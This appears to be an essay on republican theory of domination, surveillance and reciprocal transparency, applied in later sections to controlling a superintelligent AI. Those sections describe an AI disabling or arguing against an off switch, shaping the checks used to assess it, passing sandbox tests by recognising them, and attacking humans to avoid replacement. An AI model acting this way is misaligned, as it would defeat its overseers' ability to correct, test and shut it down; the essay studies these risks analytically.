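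Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent. Readability matters here because people could reasonably accept a master that optimised their freedom only if they could distinguish it from one that merely seemed to. A system that can read people while they can't read it is well placed to appear however they would like it to. Being able to read the system would help people judge whether they could live with the domination, but would not end it.

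### Rules that apply themselves

Keeping power away from machines usually means leaving it with officials, who may dominate people more than machines would. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) gives the example of police officers who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens adopted this standard democratically and can appeal against a search, the phrase is vague and the authorities will often defer to the officer's judgement, so a person on the street still depends to some extent on the officer's will.

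Pettit accepts official discretion provided that people can contest decisions and punish abuse, have good grounds for trusting the official, and share equal influence over laws that rest on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram think some domination remains even when these conditions are met, and that governments will find them hard to meet, particularly the one about trust.

They argue that replacing the officer's discretion with an automated rule is an improvement even when the rule reflects the wishes of the powerful. They quote the republican theorist Frank Lovett, who observes that once the powerful govern by public rules, their subordinates can make plans and no longer need to curry favour. A system would reduce domination further if it based its decisions only on factors that everyone could accept, and if citizens could contest those decisions.

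But people can plan around a fixed rule only if they can find out what it is. Sparks and Jayaram themselves say that people could better anticipate the results if the system were sufficiently transparent. People may find it harder to plan around a secret rule that never changes than around a moody official whom everyone knows.

The argument also depends on automated systems having no will. Sparks and Jayaram claim that people cannot sensibly blame an automated system, but they concede in a footnote that this would be false of a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, a case they set aside as remote. Their claim that an automated system cannot dominate would presumably be false of such an AI too.

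Sparks and Jayaram's own reservation about automation concerns reciprocity. A judge passes judgement on a defendant, but the defendant can also blame or resent the judge, who may feel it. Each is vulnerable to the other, though not equally. A defendant can criticise a machine that sentences him, but blaming it would make no sense. They suggest that mutual judgement may be a necessary part of freedom and equality, but they use the example of marriage to show that it is not enough. Husbands and wives could always blame each other, yet for much of history husbands still dominated their wives. Similarly, a system might dominate a resident even if each could read the other perfectly.

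### When nobody can follow the reasons

Courts, elections and appeals developed among people who can more or less understand one another. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate power have relied, without saying so, on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds. The philosopher John Rawls required rulers to give justifications that citizens could follow. Pettit's contestation requires people to be able to tell when an interference is arbitrary. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, required less, holding that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient can trust a doctor on this basis without understanding medicine, but somebody still has to be able to judge the doctor's record.

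Secrecy alone does not destroy this parity. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, although its developer kept its workings a trade secret. COMPAS was a simple statistical model that people could have understood. Rost's harder case is an AI that is useful because it reasons in ways no human can follow.

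Rost also argues that safeguards which normally back one another up would fail together. Even if a central bank says little about its reasoning, legislators can still question its governor, check whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else.

Rost then imagines a superintelligence with a limited constitutional role, which humans can suspend and must periodically reauthorise, and assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job. Legislators would not understand what it disclosed. They also could not tell whether its answers to their questions were good, so they would not know when to impose a penalty. Disclosure, questioning and penalties all depend on legislators being able to evaluate the system independently, which they no longer can.

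Rost may seem to have built this conclusion in from the start, since a ruler that nobody can understand is bound to fail under theories that require rulers to be understandable. Rost replies that existing institutions have mixed results on the same criteria. For example, central banks largely satisfy them on accountability, while sentencing by algorithm partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that an institution can meet the criteria, but not that a superintelligence ever could. The point about safeguards failing together is more useful, because it suggests looking for checks that do not depend on understanding.

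Some checks on power work without anyone judging how well it was used. A Roman dictator's powers, for example, expired after six months. Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, ended the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned immediately. A fixed term for an AI system would likewise require no insight into its reasoning, but it would require some way to make the system give up power when the term ended. According to Rost, dictators gave up power because they belonged to a community that expected them to and could punish them for staying.

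### Whether an off switch is control

An off switch is the simplest check that people can use without understanding the system. Suppose the city council can shut down its system at any time, although no councillor knows how it makes decisions. Pettit's conditions for control are a good way to judge how effective this check is.

The council's influence must not depend on the system's goodwill. If the system could disable the switch, or talk the councillors out of ever using it, the switch would work only while the system allowed it to, like a key that a master lends to a slave. Rost therefore argues that a formal power to override a system is not enough without the practical ability to use it. Engineers might try to build a switch that no system could get around, but Rost says nobody has demonstrated one that would work against a superintelligence.

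Councillors' practical capacity to shut the system down also depends on which services would stop with it. If the clinics and the job exchange would stop, councillors will put up with a great deal before they use the switch. They would have more control if the city kept enough staff and paper records to run its clinics without the system for a month.

Suppose the switch works and the city can cope without the system. The councillors still have to decide when to use the switch, but they may not need to see the system's reasoning to do so. People have overthrown governments without reading any cabinet minutes, because they could see the bread queues and the arrests. Similarly, a council that can see patients dying in the clinics can act without knowing why the system let it happen.

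But the system can also read the councillors, who cannot read it, and this weakens their power to shut it down even if no one has tampered with the switch. Rost warns that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures by which people assess it. If the city's system can predict which complaints would make the council consider a shutdown, it can deal with those and neglect the rest. An equally opaque system that could not read the councillors would have a harder time knowing what to hide.

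The residents also need a share in the control, since a council that can close every clinic at will might itself dominate them. According to Pettit, lifeguards who follow set plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current, do not dominate anyone, but they would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. The city could similarly limit the council with rules about when to use the switch, and let residents demand its use. But the rules would have to refer to events that people can observe, such as deaths or power cuts.

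Control must also steer the system in a direction people find acceptable, and an off switch is a crude way to do that. A council could use the switch to end a visible disaster, but the council would hardly close the clinics because the system had withheld one vacancy from one resident, even if she somehow found out and complained. If the switch is the only check on the system, she has almost no control over the decisions that affect her most often.

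## The case for letting the watched watch back

A council that can switch a system off would know better when to do so if residents could see what the system was doing to them. The science-fiction writer and physicist David Brin made the best-known argument for that kind of visibility in *The Transparent Society* (1998). Writing about police cameras and commercial databases, he argued that people who are going to be watched anyway should insist on watching back, which he calls "reciprocal transparency".

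### Two cities full of cameras

The book's opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two cities of the near future where tiny cameras sit on every lamp post and street crime has nearly vanished. In the first city, the pictures go only to police headquarters. In the second, anyone can use a wristwatch to see the pictures from any camera. A woman walking home late checks what is round the next corner, and a parent looks for a child who has wandered off. A police officer arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because she knows that anyone may be watching.

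The second city bans cameras from some indoor places, but not from police headquarters. Citizens can look into the camera control room and check that the officers on duty are looking only for violent crime. In Bentham's prison, visitors could also observe the inspector, but prisoners could not. In Brin's city, the people under surveillance can watch the police themselves.

Brin begins his argument for the second city by predicting that cameras and databases will spread whatever the law says, because they keep getting smaller and cheaper. He reports that the price of a disguised camera for checking on babysitters had fallen from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997. He also argues that police agencies, the rich and the technically skilled will always find ways around secrecy rules, while ordinary people will obey them or lack the means to evade them. He quotes the novelist Robert Heinlein's line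 that the chief effect of privacy laws is to "make the bugs smaller". People in the first city might even believe a false official announcement that the cameras had gone.

If Brin is right, a rule against looking mainly stops the weak from looking, and the only real choice is whether to let them look as the powerful do. Once everyone can look, an official who abuses power is likely to be caught, and so is a neighbour who snoops. Brin uses a restaurant to illustrate the point about snooping.

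Brin argues that openness can protect privacy better than barriers do, using the example of a crowded restaurant. People can hold private conversations there partly because of manners and partly because anyone who stares risks being caught, which is more embarrassing than being seen with food in one's teeth. If regulators required paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a small hole in the paper and watch with no risk of being caught.

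The analogy works for staring because others can see the starer turn his head, but someone can read a stranger's purchase records without any visible sign. For the stranger to catch him, the database would have to log everyone who opened a file and let the stranger read the log. In the second city, the view into the control room serves this purpose. Whoever runs a database would have to build an equivalent, and the people most likely to misuse the records have the least reason to build it.

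### What Brin says about privacy

Brin thinks privacy is still possible and worth protecting. He writes "I like privacy!" in the first chapter, and *In Defense of a Transparent Society* calls it "an inherent human need". Homes are sacrosanct in the second city. But he argues that privacy depends on accountability, because a free people can demand some privacy, while people who cannot hold the powerful to account will eventually lose both. If he had to choose, he would therefore keep accountability.

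*In Defense of a Transparent Society* answers the security expert Bruce Schneier, who objected that new information is worth more to those who already have power. It also considers the alternative of exposing only the powerful. Brin asks who would decide who counts as powerful, and expects that elites would write the definition and exploit every exception.

This is a fair warning about how such rules get drafted, but the line can be drawn. Many legal systems treat a police officer on duty differently from the same person at home. *A Neo-Republican Theory of Just State Surveillance* (2020) also looks for a position between total exposure and hiding. It accepts that surveillance by states working closely with technology companies is a serious potential source of domination, but argues that it can also serve legitimate purposes. It therefore objects to private technical efforts that simply try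 to block it.

### Watching from below

The inventor and academic Steve Mann coined the word "sousveillance" for watching from below, replacing the French *sur* ("over") in "surveillance" with *sous* ("under"). The best-known early case is from 1991, when George Holliday filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. Few people had a video camera to hand then, but nearly everyone does now.

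*Crossing Lenses* (Newell, 2014) describes citizens' recordings of officials as a form of reciprocal transparency that preserves liberty. *Transparent Lives and the Surveillance State* (Newell, 2015) develops this idea into a republican theory, using police cameras and public records in Washington State as its main cases. Newell argues that citizens gain some antipower, the power to act in return, from the right to record officials at work and to obtain the records the state keeps.

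The right to records matters because much of what the police do would not show up on film. A patrol car with a number-plate reader adds the location of every car it passes to a database, but a bystander would see only the patrol car. People can find out what the database contains by requesting its records.

Even with both rights, citizens see much less of the state than it sees of them. Newell quotes the sociologist Gary Marx, who points out that citizens can attend hearings and file requests but cannot tap an official's telephone or read other people's tax returns. This is not reciprocal transparency in the strict sense, since neither the degree nor the methods are comparable. It might still be enough, because a citizen who wants to stop the police from misusing a database needs to know what they do with it but does not need the police chief's medical history.

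Newell also concedes that rights to privacy, speech and information mean much less if the government could change them on a whim without fear that the public would overrule it. This fits the view that control matters more than visibility, since the right to look back depends partly on the control it is supposed to provide.

Watching back can also harm third parties. Newell imagines a man, Charles, who requests police footage recorded inside his neighbours' flats and posts the most sensational parts on a blog. One video shows a badly injured child, and Charles tells his readers that it shows abuse, although the child had fallen down the stairs. Charles is using a law meant to help citizens check the police to expose his neighbours instead. Because his blog is anonymous, he doesn't risk the embarrassment that restrains Brin's diners. Newell would always let people obtain footage of their own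 encounters with the police, but would blur bystanders and release recordings made inside a home only if the person living there agreed.

### From seeing to stopping

On 25 May 2020 Darnella Frazier, a teenager, filmed the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes. The Social Science Research Council (2021) recounts her testimony that she had felt powerless to help him and could only take out her phone. A jury later convicted Chauvin of murder.

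The video led to a conviction because five conditions held:

- **Access.** Frazier was close enough to film, and the police did not control her recording.
- **Attention.** Millions of people watched it.
- **Understanding.** Viewers needed no training to see what Chauvin was doing.
- **Acting together.** Enough people protested at once that officials could not simply wait for them to lose interest.
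- **Sanction.** A court could imprison Chauvin whether or not he accepted its judgement.

A break anywhere in this chain can leave the powerful party unpunished. If each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The links are not really independent, since a shocking video attracts both attention and protesters, but the calculation shows how a society can be quite good at every step and still let most abuses pass.

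The last link can fail even when the others hold. In 2014 a bystander filmed a New York police officer choking Eric Garner, who died. The video spread worldwide and drew large protests, but a grand jury declined to indict the officer, and the city took five years to dismiss him. The Social Science Research Council's review questions the idea that filming by Black witnesses is a great equaliser, and asks what people lose by relying too heavily on video testimony. Even when every link holds, as in Minneapolis, the consequences come after the event. Frazier's video could not save Floyd, though the conviction may make other officers more careful.

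Brin's own examples suggest that cameras alone would not be enough. He writes that police officers keep arresting people for recording them and that judges keep throwing the cases out. These rulings support the right to record, but the people arrested still depended on judges whom the police had to obey. Brin also observes that nearly every new Latin American nation copied the checks and balances of the United States constitution in the early nineteenth century, and that none stayed consistently free. He attributes the difference to a popular culture of suspicion towards authority in the United States. That explanation is too simple, because the countries differed in many other ways, but it implies that even Brin expects formal rights to fail where few people use them.

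Republican political theorists would put most weight on whether people can contest what they record. *Republican Policing from Consent to Contestation* argues that the legitimacy of policing depends on whether people have adequate means to contest arbitrary police interference, rather than on their supposed consent. Footage helps someone contest an arrest if there is a body to hear the complaint and act on it.

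### What happened when police officers wore cameras

Brin hoped cameras would greatly improve behaviour. He reports that crime in the English town of King's Lynn fell to a seventieth of its former level in and around the areas with cameras. Newell cites several later studies in which public cameras had little or no effect on crime. Researchers have since put cameras on police officers and measured the effects, sometimes assigning the cameras at random, which gives much better evidence than comparing one town before and after cameras were installed.

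The first such trial ran for a year in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, randomly assigned 988 police shifts to be worked with or without cameras. Officers were about twice as likely to use force on the shifts without cameras. Complaints from the public fell from 0.7 per 1,000 contacts before the trial to 0.07 during it.

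These results helped persuade many people that cameras work, but they rest on small numbers. The website Crime in America gives the counts as 17 uses of force on shifts without cameras and 8 on shifts with them. If three of the 17 had happened on camera shifts instead, the counts would have been 14 and 11. Complaints fell compared with earlier years, but CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such studies, reports no statistically significant difference in complaints between the two kinds of shift. The same 54 officers worked both, so those who wore a camera one day may have stayed polite without one the next. Or something else may have changed in Rialto that year. The police chief was also one of the researchers, and the department helped pay for the study.

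The trial in Washington, D.C. was much larger. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and left another 1,035 without. Most officers complied with their assignments. Those with cameras uploaded an average of 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for the rest. The researchers compared officers in the city's seven police districts over at least seven months.

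| Outcome | Estimated effect of cameras, per 1,000 officers a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | 74 more | 87 |
| Complaints from the public | 57 more | 41 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | 128 fewer | 277 |

None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. According to the ABA Journal, the result for force is compatible with anything from 95 fewer incidents to 250 more. So cameras may have reduced force a little in Washington, but there is no sign of the halving seen in Rialto.

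Yokum and colleagues consider several explanations. Officers and civilians may have stopped noticing the cameras. The cameras might also have changed everyone's behaviour, since officers with and without them answered about a third of calls together. But neither group used force less often or drew fewer complaints after the cameras arrived.

The explanation most favorable to Brin is that bystanders' phones and street cameras had already made the police as careful as cameras could make them. Washington would then already have resembled the second city, and one more camera would have made no difference. The researchers tested this by looking at force used at night, when fewer other cameras are recording, and again found no effect. They had not planned this test in advance, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the main results.

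Other trials have also fallen short of early hopes. White, Gaub and Todak, in *Exploring the potential for body-worn cameras to reduce violence in police-citizen encounters*, note that a few early studies found fewer complaints and less force, but several later ones did not. Yokum and colleagues cite a series of British and American trials in which force seemed to rise at some sites and fall at others. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* rates an Australian programme as having negative effects on both outcomes.

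### Who held the footage

These studies don't directly test Brin's second city, because the public could not watch through the cameras. In Washington, the police stored the videos, and the researchers counted uses of force that officers had reported themselves. One of the three researchers worked in the police chief's office. In Rialto, officers' recordings went into an online system at the end of each shift. The researchers had full access to it, but the experiment did not include public viewing.

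A body camera points away from the officer and towards the citizen, and its footage goes to the police, as it does in the first city. The Washington trial therefore shows that recording officers for their own department did little to change how they behaved. It did not test whether they would have behaved differently if anyone in the city could watch.

A police department that controls its footage may withhold it. According to Newell, the Seattle police fought several lawsuits over requests for patrol-car videos, citing the privacy of bystanders. They also claimed that they could seal a video for three years and then destroy it, by which time most people could no longer sue. Newell thinks body cameras can support public oversight only if officers cannot choose which encounters to record and citizens can get the footage to dispute a charge or challenge an officer's conduct. He also mentions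 the view that officers will behave better only if they expect someone to watch the recordings. They have little reason to expect this when each of them records several hundred videos a year.

### Telling voters about their politicians

Body-camera trials test the early links in the chain by measuring whether recording changes behaviour before anyone is punished. Elections can be used to test the later links, because voters already have a sanction that politicians cannot refuse.

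Metaketa I was a set of coordinated field experiments on whether voters use that sanction when someone tells them how their politicians have performed. Research teams planned seven trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, India, Mexico and Uganda, but the Indian trial did not go ahead. Shortly before an election, each team gave information about politicians to randomly chosen voters or communities and compared them with others who did not receive it. In Mexico, voters received leaflets about how their local government had spent or misspent public money. The teams agreed on common measures and a joint analysis before they saw any results, so nobody could pick out the successful trials afterwards.

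Thad Dunning and colleagues published the joint results in 2019. Overall, they found no evidence that the information changed whether or how people voted.

Unlike in the camera trials, the people being watched could not withhold the information. Much of it came from official sources such as public auditors, and researchers and their local partners decided what to pass on. Voters were given the information and could already vote, so the failure must lie somewhere between receiving the information and acting on it at the ballot. Some voters may have ignored or distrusted a leaflet, and others may have understood it but cared more about a candidate's party. Voters who did want to punish a politician also could not be sure that their neighbours would do the same. The overall result cannot separate these explanations.

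Information may still matter to voters. In the experiments, outsiders gave voters fairly dry facts once, late in a campaign. Voters learn about a scandal differently, through months of newspaper reports and conversations at work. But much of what a government or a company discloses about itself is more like the facts in the experiments than like a scandal.

### The same chain with a superintelligent system

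Access would be harder in the city with the superintelligent system, because there is nothing on the street to film. The resident who lost a vacancy would need records that the system itself creates, so she would depend on it even more than people in Seattle depended on the police. She also could not easily get a court to order their release. Newell points out that American legal challenges to secret mass surveillance failed because the people bringing them could not show that the state had interfered with them in particular, and she could not show this either.

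Attention would be scarce as well. A decision to delay a bill would not draw millions of observers, and the system might make a hundred thousand such decisions a day. Residents who compare their cases may also find no common pattern if the system treats each of them differently.

A superintelligence would strain the link of understanding most. In Minneapolis, people could understand what they saw almost effortlessly, which is probably why filming the police looks so promising as a model. Even ordinary government records can be hard to follow or incomplete, as Newell notes, but an expert can usually explain them. There may be no human expert who can explain a superintelligence's records. *‘Digital citizen vigilance’ makes republican theory real* presents an optimistic view of citizens using AI tools to analyse official documents and publicise what they find. Such tools could help, but the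 residents would then have to decide whether to trust a tool's account of a system that neither they nor the system's makers can follow.

In the voter experiments, informing people did not lead them to act together, or at least no such effect showed up in the votes. A system that reads every resident could make acting together even harder, because it might identify the likely organisers of a protest early and give each of them a reason to stay at home. That reason could be an unusually good job offer in another district rather than a threat.

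Accountability also requires someone able to impose a sanction. Other officers could arrest Chauvin and a prison could hold him, because he was one man in a state with stronger institutions. Hamilton argues that technology companies already innovate too quickly for state institutions to hold them accountable effectively. Courts could still fine or imprison the people who run the city's system, which might be enough as long as those people control it. If they do not, somebody has to be able to stop the system itself, and filming it will not give them that ability. Brin allows for such cases in *The Transparent Society*, whose contents page warns that under some conditions "transparency will fail to deliver accountability", and that secrecy may then be the only hope for the "little guy".

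## What mutual disclosure does when one party is far stronger

In Brin's second city, everyone can look through the same cameras, but some people can do far more than others with what they see. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, Schneier (2008) argues that this difference defeats the case for mutual disclosure.

### Power as an exponent

In one of Schneier's examples, a police officer stops someone and asks for identification. Once the officer has her name, he can search databases for it, open a record under it or add it to a watch list. If she asks for his identification in return, she can do very little with his name. Schneier's other example is a patient whose doctor tells him to undress. It would make no sense for the patient to ask the doctor to undress first.

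The doctor's case differs slightly from the officer's. Seeing the doctor's body is of no use to the patient, but seeing the doctor's surgical record might be, at least if the patient could go to someone else. So the trade fails partly because the two disclosures don't serve comparable purposes, and the patient would be helped if the doctor disclosed something more useful. The person the officer stopped, however, couldn't put the officer on a watch list no matter what the officer disclosed.

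Schneier suggests treating a party's existing power as the exponent in an equation for the value of new information to that party. He doesn't give the equation, but a toy version shows the idea. Let x units of information be worth x to a weak party and x³ to a strong one. If both go from 2 units to 4, the value rises from 2 to 4 for the weak party and from 8 to 64 for the strong one. Both have disclosed the same amount, but the gap between them has grown from 6 to 60.

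Schneier concludes that forcing openness on government is generally good, because it narrows the gap in power, while forcing it on ordinary people widens that gap and is generally bad. His example is Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and the detective later denied under oath that he had questioned him. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges.

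This case supports Schneier's policy better than it supports his equation. Crespo had almost no power, yet one recording cut the sentence he was offered by more than half. The recording helped him because a court with authority over the detective would consider it. The relevant exponent may therefore include the power of anyone who will act on a person's behalf.

Brin also hoped that people could restrain the intolerant by exposing their private failings. McCluskey replies in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* that this works only when everyone's secrets matter about equally. If a gay man in a hostile town and a neighbour who cheats at cards exposed each other, only the gay man would have to move away.

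### A buyer and a seller

A simple model of a sale makes the objection more precise. A seller has one item, which costs him nothing to supply. The buyer's value for it, v, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only she knows it. If the seller names a price p, she buys when v is at least p, which happens with probability 1 − p. His expected profit is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. At that price, the buyer buys half the time and gains 1/4 on average when she does, so her expected gain is 1/8.

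Now suppose the seller can read v and makes a final offer. He charges the buyer v, or slightly less, and she accepts. He gains 1/2 on average, the mean of v, and she gets nothing. Trade is more efficient because a sale now always takes place, which raises the total expected gain from 3/8 to 1/2. But the seller takes all of that increase, as well as the 1/8 that used to go to the buyer.

Letting the buyer read the seller in return does not help her. She learns that the item cost him nothing, but his offer is final, so she still has to pay v or go without. If she made the final offer instead, the same fact would be worth 1/2 to her, because she could offer next to nothing and he would accept.

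The result is different if both sides know everything and have equal bargaining power. They then split the gain, and each expects 1/4.

| Arrangement | Seller expects | Buyer expects |
|---|---|---|
| The seller doesn't know her value and names a price | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| The seller reads her value and makes a final offer | 1/2 | 0 |
| The same, and she also knows his cost | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both know everything and bargain as equals | 1/4 | 1/4 |

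Full openness thus gives the buyer twice as much as secrecy does if she bargains as an equal, and nothing if she can't bargain at all. If she can secure a share s of the gain, she expects s/2 under openness, compared with 1/8 under secrecy. So Brin's remedy does not require equal power in this model, but a buyer who can secure less than a quarter of the gain is better off with secrecy.

Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, use the same example to ask what happens when the buyer controls her own data. If she can only reveal everything or nothing, disclosure to a monopolist never helps her, and she may lose her whole gain. For example, if the seller assumes that any buyer who reveals nothing has a high value, and charges her 1, she gains nothing whether she discloses or not.

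The buyer does better if she can prove that her value lies in some range without revealing the exact figure. Suppose the ranges are 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4, and so on. The seller's best price for each range is its lowest value. Buyers with values above 1/2 still pay 1/2, and those with lower values, who would otherwise have gone without, can now buy at a lower price. The buyer's expected gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6 and the seller's from 1/4 to 1/3.

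When the seller is a monopolist, partial disclosure of this kind is better for the buyer than secrecy or full disclosure, but only while she controls how much the seller learns. A system that could infer how much she values the product from years of her messages and journeys would remove that control.

### Dividing the strong and pooling the weak

Brin accepts that Schneier's sentence about power and information may be true, but says it is just as true of secrets, and more alarming when applied to them. In his view, free societies have dealt with the problem by setting elites against one another, for example unions against management and regulators against corporations. They have also let citizens raise their common "Schneier exponent" by pooling their influence, through campaigning organisations and more recently through "smart mobs" that form online.

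Both methods work in the model of the sale. If two sellers offer the same item and both can read the buyer, they undercut each other until the price falls to zero, and she gets the whole 1/2. When the rival products differ, Ali and colleagues find that even all-or-nothing disclosure can help buyers. Buyers with little preference between the products can prove it and get a discount, while those who strongly prefer one seller disclose nothing. Buyers who pool their bargaining through a union may also push their share above a quarter.

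It is much less clear that people could divide superintelligent systems against each other. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that if millions of copies of one system share the same goals and can coordinate, it makes sense to treat them as a single decision-maker. Such copies would not compete with each other. Salib and Goldstein add that the first very capable system might crowd out investment in others. Systems from rival companies might compete at first and then collude, as Brin concedes human elites keep doing.

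Pooling works when people can withhold something the powerful party needs, such as labour, purchases or votes. It could work against a company that runs a superintelligence and depends on paying customers. But Salib and Goldstein describe a class of "high-power" systems that could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it, in which case pooling would give people no leverage.

Brin's remark about secrets is the point that applies best to superintelligent systems. A human conspiracy needs accomplices, any of whom may talk, while a single system could keep a plan secret. This is a good reason to make the system readable. But Schneier also wants openness from the powerful, and the remark gives ordinary people no reason to be open in return.

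The powerful do not always need secrecy to protect them. McCluskey points out that slavery and apartheid had the open support of large parts of the population. Sugar import quotas survive publicity because each person who pays for them loses too little to change their vote. A system that took a little from every resident might survive publicity for the same reason.

### What opacity costs the system

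The seller in the model had no reason to let the buyer read him, but a stronger party does when it needs the weaker one's trust.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to let a system manage her savings. If she declines, she and the system get 1 each. If she trusts it and it honours her trust, they get 2 each. If it betrays her, she gets 0 and it gets 3. She believes there is a 20% chance that it is honest, so trusting it would bring her 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. That is less than the 1 she gets by declining, so she declines. Trusting it would make sense only if she thought it more likely than not to be honest. If the system is in fact honest, each gets 1 less than if she had trusted it, because she can't tell that it is honest.

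Now suppose there is a test that honest systems pass 90% of the time and dishonest ones 10% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the system is honest is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%,

which is enough for her to trust it. If dishonest systems pass 60% of the time, the result is 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%, and she still declines. The test changes her decision only if dishonest systems pass less than 22.5% of the time, so a mediocre test is worth nothing to her. This also assumes that she knows how often they pass, which is hard to measure on real models.

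The better test raises an honest system's expected payoff from 1 to 1.9, and hers from 1 to 1.1. Honest systems therefore gain the most from good tests and might reasonably help pay for them. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) likewise notes that a party that wants to be trusted might make its robot easier to understand or subsidise the cost of simulating it.

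*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses a similar case in which checking costs money. Alice has $100,000 in savings. An AI assistant from a company called Bobble could use the savings to earn $50,000, to be split evenly, or could steal them all. Without a way to check, Alice declines. Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, which lets her pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it would do.

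The check makes a better outcome possible, but it does not eliminate cheating. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would skip the $7,000 check, and Bobble would then have a reason to cheat. In the cooperative equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), Bobble cheats 7% of the time and Alice checks five times out of six. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The rate of cheating is proportional to the cost of the check, so a $1,000 check would reduce it to 1%. But there is still another equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice, expecting this, leaves without checking.

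Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either cannot tell that it is in the sandbox or cannot act on knowing. A superintelligence might well be able to tell and to act on it. If every dishonest system recognised the test and passed, while honest ones still failed 10% of the time by accident, a pass would lower the woman's estimate of the probability that the system is honest from 20% to 18%.

In these examples, the woman gains from being able to read the system, whether or not it can read her. Simulation does not always help both sides, though. Kovařík and colleagues show that it benefits only the simulating side in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It can harm both sides when their cooperation depends on the simulated party keeping something private.

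### When each side already knows the worst

People and AI systems can fail to cooperate for reasons other than a lack of trust. Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and a capable AI system with different goals. By default, the law treats the system as its owner's property. An owner will want to replace a system that shares 40% of the owner's goals with one that shares 80%, and the system will want to prevent this. Each side can either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other.

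| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Reading the other side's goals does not help in this model, because both sides already know them. If humans and the system could each see everything the other wanted, each would still see that the other does best by attacking. If a successful surprise attack brought only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace, and reading each other's goals could remove the fear that leads to war. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might be a "game of assurance" like this, but they focus on the prisoner's dilemma because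 it is harder to escape.

Disclosure might even start a conflict. When one side is stronger now but the other will be stronger later, the first has a reason to attack while it can. A system that revealed unwelcome goals and rapidly growing abilities would give its owners that reason. Schneier's objection then applies to the machine, which is weaker than the people inspecting it and cannot safely be frank with them.

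Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would solve the problem. Humans would give something up whenever they honoured it, so the system would expect them to abandon it eventually. They propose instead that the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, humans might trade computing power for a cancer treatment, then make many more small bargains. Over time the trade would be worth more to both sides than anything either could seize by attacking.

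Trade has the advantage that neither side needs to know what the other is thinking. Each can check what the other delivered and stop dealing if it was cheated. But a system that planned to attack once it was strong enough would also honour small bargains until then. The proposal also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to sell long after AI systems become better at every task, if the systems' time is valuable enough that they leave some tasks to people. Salib and Goldstein are less hopeful about high-power systems.

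### Agents that read each other's code

Reading the other side can resolve a prisoner's dilemma if it reveals how that side will decide, not just what it wants. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by replacing their own.

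Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 points each. If one player switches to a program that defects, the programs no longer match, so the other player's CliqueBot defects too. The switch lowers the first player's score from 2 to 1, even though the game is played only once.

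CliqueBot is fragile because changing a single comma in either program ends the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that cooperate if they can prove mathematically that the other program will too. They can cooperate with programs written quite differently from themselves, and they never cooperate with one that defects. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. This works even if the other program is hard to interpret, as long as it can be run.

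Here, if the AI can read humans but they can't read it, they can't base their behaviour on its plans. It can then defect without changing what they do, and because they expect this, they defect too. This is the best support in game theory for the idea that mutual reading achieves something that one-way reading can't.

People do not have source code to submit, but Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, treat company bylaws and constitutions as programs. A law that committed humans to leave a system alone only while the system verifiably left them alone would be a rough equivalent, but a weaker commitment than code, because legislators can repeal a law after the system has read it.

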